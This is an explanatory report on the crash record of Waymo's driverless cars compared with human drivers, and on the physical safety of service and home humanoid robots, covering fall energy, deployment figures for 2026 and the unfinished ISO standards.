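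Christensen's yardstick counts only deaths, while Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. The proof therefore requires at least 474 million miles, unless one counts only crashes that the driverless car caused, in which case the human figure has to change too. With no fatal crashes, the rule of three would require 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's 271 million. At roughly 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed that mark around the end of August 2026.

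Even if all three serious crashes were fatal, the fleet would have averaged one fatal crash per 90 million miles, close to Christensen's figure. The record is therefore compatible with his standard but does not yet prove that Waymo meets it. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, and it probably applies largely to deaths too, because driverless cars don't drink or fall asleep. But a rare software fault could still kill people without first causing smaller injuries.

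The comparison is also limited because the human benchmark leaves out freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. The figures come from only five areas, while the service had reached 11 American cities by July 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS*.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

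The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure counts only crashes with injuries and gives more weight to the busy areas where its taxis drive. For all injury crashes, the two sources give nearly the same reduction, 81% and 82%.

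Raw crash counts can mislead. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Insurers want more than crash rates before they price driverless miles differently. An American insurers' association asked for data on causes, severity and repair costs, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). By contrast, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) objected that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

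None of this tests the three-year yardstick. Waymo employees remotely advise its cars when they get stuck, and the company's crash figures do not include how often that happens.

The results also do not apply to other companies. American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but therefore could not calculate either company's crash rate.

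## Service robots, home robots and humanoids, 2024 to 2026

Contributors to the Computing Community Consortium's 2024 roadmap saw a gap in standards outside industry. The standards they listed as established cover only robot arms, collaborative work and mobile robots in factories and warehouses. The gap matters because nobody trains hotel guests, patients or toddlers to deal with robots.

### Robots among untrained people

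The contributors aimed for a "zero learning curve". A home robot should be useful out of the box, ask only a few questions during setup and keep learning about the household for as long as it is there. It should also recognise each member of the family, since they may want different things.

This goal conflicts with certification, which the contributors also wanted. A test laboratory examines a robot with one version of its software. If the robot then changes its behaviour every week to suit the family, it will soon behave differently from the robot that was tested. A maker could let the robot learn preferences, such as where the cups go, but lock the software that controls speed and force. The contributors did not discuss this, but a division of this kind seems necessary.

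They also wanted robots to be "invisible in use". Christensen expresses a similar idea in an article by Temasek, the Singapore investment company where he held a fellowship. He compares AI to electricity, which people want to be "safe, reliable, accessible and easy to use". The comparison also suggests how to achieve this, because electricity in the home became safe largely through fuses, insulation and wiring rules. But a robot that moves around people, unlike wiring in a wall, should not be too invisible, because volunteers in the Stockholm corridor disliked a robot that gave no sign of having noticed them.

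The contributors wanted people to trust robots enough to use them, but not so much that they would let one carry boiling water past a child. The Roomba owners who thought their robot was learning trusted it too much. A human shape may encourage this mistake, because people could expect a machine with a face and hands to know what a person knows.

The robot's shape also affects what it can see. If its cameras are in its head, people will expect the head to move naturally, and the contributors noted that this sometimes means looking away from the user. While looking away, the robot could lose sight of a child in its path unless it has other sensors.

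A family can agree to have cameras in the house, but the contributors thought consent also had to cover bystanders who haven't agreed, such as a plumber or a visiting friend. They pointed out that privacy laws differ from place to place. They also worried that strangers might hijack a robot by voice command, or exploit the affection people feel for it.

In 2024, according to the contributors, robots did not yet support users with accents, speech disfluencies or languages missing from the training data. Models trained without data from wheelchair users or stroke survivors may also misclassify those people's actions. The contributors presented this mainly as a barrier to medical and assistive robots, but it is also a safety problem, because a robot that cannot recognise the words of a man with a stammer telling it to stop is more dangerous to him than to someone whose speech it can recognise.

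### Hotels, then care homes, then homes

Christensen told VettaFi, in the interview on ETF Trends, that Hollywood was in some sense roboticists' biggest enemy because it had sold the idea that robots can do anything immediately. He was thinking of companies that promise a $30,000 humanoid that will have the house clean when its owner gets home from work. "Nobody in robotics believes this is even remotely credible yet," he said. This is an exaggeration, since these companies employ roboticists too, but he gave specific reasons for his doubts.

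One was hands. Christensen said a human fingertip has 400 to 500 sensors and that building a mechanical hand to match is still a research topic. The 2024 roadmap gives 241 nerve fibres per square centimetre, or about 480 for a fingertip of about 2 cm², which is consistent with his figure. Touch matters for safety as well as skill, because a robot that cannot feel an object slipping has to grip harder, which could injure an old person's wrist.

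The other was common sense. He said a robot doesn't know that a pie is a cake or where things go in a pantry, and that every household organises its pantry differently. Language models now have general knowledge about pies, so that part of his argument is probably out of date. But a robot can't work out from general knowledge where a particular family keeps its flour, although it could ask. Mistakes of this kind can also be dangerous, since even a robot with excellent hands could put the bleach next to the juice.

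Christensen expects robots to clean hotel rooms first, then work in managed care, and only later enter homes. A hotel with 200 rooms may have just a few layouts, so a robot can practise the same job many times a day. The guests are usually out, and trained staff are nearby.

Rooms in a care home are still similar, but they have residents in them. Many residents are frail, and a person with dementia may not step aside, or may grab the robot's arm. The 2024 contributors hoped robots would help older people move from bed to wheelchair, dress, eat and use the toilet. A robot has to touch people to do this work, so it cannot rely on keeping its distance for safety.

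Private homes have no staff to step in, and robots there must also deal with children, pets and far more kinds of task. *The hardest thing for a robot to do is become useful*, from the Singapore university SUTD, contrasts a factory, which repeats one process thousands of times, with a home, where thousands of processes each happen occasionally.

A robot can become less safe when it moves to the next stage, even if its software stays the same. Suppose it fails to detect 0.1% of the people who walk past it and 5% of those in wheelchairs. In a hotel where 2% of the people it meets use wheelchairs, it misses about 0.2% of people overall. In a care home where 40% use wheelchairs, it misses about 2%, which is ten times the rate in the hotel.

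The order makes more sense as a ranking of how varied the settings are than of how vulnerable the people in them are. Care-home residents are more fragile than most families, so the second stage may be the hardest for physical safety. Working in empty hotel rooms gives a robot practice with objects such as towels but very little with people, so a company moving from hotels to care would need new evidence on how its robot behaves when somebody leans on it. The risk also depends on the task. Andromeda designed Abi, a humanoid featured in Automated (2025), to keep older people in care homes company, which is much less risky than lifting them.

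People who sell or promote robots largely agree that robots will reach homes later than other settings. In an interview with Investment Reports (2025), Jeff Cardenas of the humanoid maker Apptronik put manufacturing, healthcare and hospitality before homes. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robotics trade group, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), expects humanoids to become common in factories and warehouses within a decade but probably not in homes soon, according to Koetsier's *Humanoids and manufacturing*.

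Christensen has interests on several sides of this argument. In the same interview, he said humanoid companies were massively overvalued and traditional robotics companies probably undervalued. VettaFi, which published his remarks, earns licensing fees from funds that track the ROBO Global indexes he advises on. His biography on a speakers' site, *Henrik I. Christensen*, lists him as a co-founder of ROBO Global and Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots that could compete with humanoids.

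But he also works on the problems he describes. During his fellowship he advised Temasek's companies on home technologies. The UC San Diego Contextual Robotics Institute's *Press Clips* lists a September 2025 interview with A3 about using AI to program robot hands. Because he would benefit from better robot hands, his pessimism about them is a little more credible.

The 2024 roadmap also supports his doubts, though he edited it. It says that humanoids are complex and expensive and may not be the best choice for many specific uses, especially in homes.

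### Why a humanoid cannot just switch off

The contributors call for fail-safes, which are easiest to build into a machine that is safe when it stops. When someone cuts the power to an industrial arm, its brakes lock the joints and hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power is cut.

The energy of a fall is considerable even for a light robot. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, gives the maker's figures for NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is 1.68 m tall and weighs about 30 kg. If its weight is evenly spread, its centre of mass is 0.84 m above the floor, and a fall releases:

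E = m × g × h = 30 × 9.81 × 0.84 ≈ 247 J

In the factory example of a blow to the chest, the force limit corresponds to about 1.6 J. A falling NEO has more than 150 times that energy, though much of it would go into the floor, the soft cover and the bending joints rather than the person underneath. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 m/s, where L is its height. Starting from a lean of 2°, it would take about a second and a half to fall, so an alert adult could step aside but a baby on a rug could not get out of the way.

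Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and Rethink Robotics, advises people to stay 3 m away from full-size walking robots. At that distance, a robot of NEO's height could stumble about 1.3 m toward a person and then fall flat without hitting them. Keeping that distance would also rule out most housework while anyone is in the room. Brooks is chief technology officer of Robust.AI (Heater, *Rodney Brooks on Robotics, AI, and the Future of Automation*), which Christensen co-founded, so the two men's views are not fully independent.

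For robots with the same build and materials, the energy of a fall grows with the fourth power of height, because weight grows with the cube of height and the centre of mass rises in proportion. A robot half as tall falls with one-sixteenth of the energy, so small humanoids can fall over near people with much less risk.

1X relies on NEO's light, soft body for safety. This helps, but the robot is advertised as able to carry 25 kg. That load would nearly double the weight that falls if NEO toppled, and it could be something hard, such as a box of books. NEO could also walk into someone. If it is treated as one solid 30 kg mass moving at its normal 1.4 m/s, the factory formula gives a force of about 920 N on the person's chest without padding. The robot's cover would have to compress by about 11 cm to bring this down to the 280 N limit. The real force would be lower because the robot's joints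 give way, but the limit is for adult workers, and a child might need a lower one.

NEO's listed top speed of 6.2 m/s is harder to justify in a home. At that speed it would have about 580 J of kinetic energy, more than twice the energy of a fall. Capping the speed in software would be an obvious precaution.

Agility, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, puts more weight on detecting people and reacting before they come close. This approach depends on how quickly the robot can reach a stable position. If a robot reacts in 0.1 s and then takes 2 s to crouch safely, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 3.4 m in the meantime, so the robot has to detect people from further away than that. This is feasible in a long warehouse aisle but often won't be in a living room, where someone may get up from the sofa right beside the robot.

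Crouching also requires power and working software, so it doesn't protect against a fault that disables either. Backup batteries and duplicate controllers would reduce that risk but add cost and weight. A wide, wheeled base avoids most of the problem, but then the robot cannot climb stairs.

Companies commonly keep humanoids that work autonomously in a separate area, fenced off from staff, according to CNET's *Biggest Problems Humanoid Robots Face in 2026*. Industrial arms were fenced off in the same way before collaborative robots were introduced. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists safety systems that let humanoids work without fences as one of four things makers must develop before humanoids can spread widely.

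### Where humanoids are by late 2026

The makers' prices are now lower than in the promise that Christensen dismissed. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and that 1X planned to get it into American homes at the end of 2026. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and people would operate it remotely. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot on sale that an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset still controlled.

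Remote operation makes up for a robot's lack of common sense by relying on a human operator's. It also lets a stranger see inside the house, which makes the contributors' concern about bystanders more pressing. It is hard to pay for, too, since a $499 monthly subscription comes to less than $17 a day, enough for about an hour of an operator's time at a modest wage. The 2024 contributors had already rejected remote control as the answer for home care because employing one person per robot would not be feasible.

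Humanoid robots' hands have improved, but problems remain. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy it needs for everyday chores. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk cited durability and AI as well as hands when he delayed customer deliveries of Tesla's humanoid.

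Jan Liphardt, who runs the robot-software company OpenMind, argued in Koetsier's *Robots won’t do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt* that loading a dishwasher is a poor use for an expensive humanoid because people do it for little pay. That would remain true for some time even if the robot's hands worked.

Factories are only slightly further ahead. Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362, with no robot sales. Nine facilities had committed to its robots, but customers had confirmed only one deployment, and the flagship customer had three robots. A related party has also ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, with shipping due in 2027. These figures fit Christensen's claim that promises are easy to make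 and hard to deliver, although a large order could quickly change them.

Boston Dynamics plans customer pilots of its Atlas humanoid for 2028, and its owner, Hyundai, has committed to building 30,000 a year from 2030, according to *Automated with Brian Heater*. Fortune (2025) reported that conventional industrial robots still do single tasks with a speed and precision that are hard for humanoids to match.

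The worldwide totals look much less favourable to his scepticism. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 so far that year, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Many of these robots may do little work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that companies installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but only a few thousand were working and buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment.

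Christensen seems right so far about housework, but his account of how humanoids would reach the public seems wrong, or at least incomplete. They are appearing as attractions before they have mastered hotel rooms. A theme park is a harder safety problem than an empty bedroom because excited children may run up to a robot and hug it. However, the robot's task is easier there, and an operator can put it on a stage or behind a rope.

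### Two unfinished standards

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 addresses the falling problem in industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 the committee was still reviewing the draft, which had to pass further votes before publication. This first part covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover fitting robots into a particular site, where loads, floors and walking routes affect the risk.

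The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. This leaves out homes, as well as the theme parks and shops behind much of the recent growth. The draft also excludes robots that move solely under an operator's control. A remotely driven NEO in a family kitchen could be excluded for both reasons. Christensen's first stage is a borderline case, because a hotel may keep guests out of a room during cleaning but would struggle to keep them out of the corridor.

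For non-industrial uses, ISO refers readers of the draft to other standards, such as ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. A revision was under way in 2026. Critics object that ISO 13482 sets no limits or test methods. A maker may have to reduce the risk from a collision, for example, without being told how hard the robot may hit someone or how to measure the impact. Two laboratories could then test the same robot and reach different conclusions.

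One reason for caution about fixed limits is that ISO 13482 has to cover very different machines and people. A force that is harmless to a healthy adult could break an old person's hip. The solution could be separate limits for different groups, along with a standard fall test using child-sized and adult-sized dummies. Without something like this, a family comparing two home humanoids has little to go on except the makers' own descriptions of how soft and careful the robots are.
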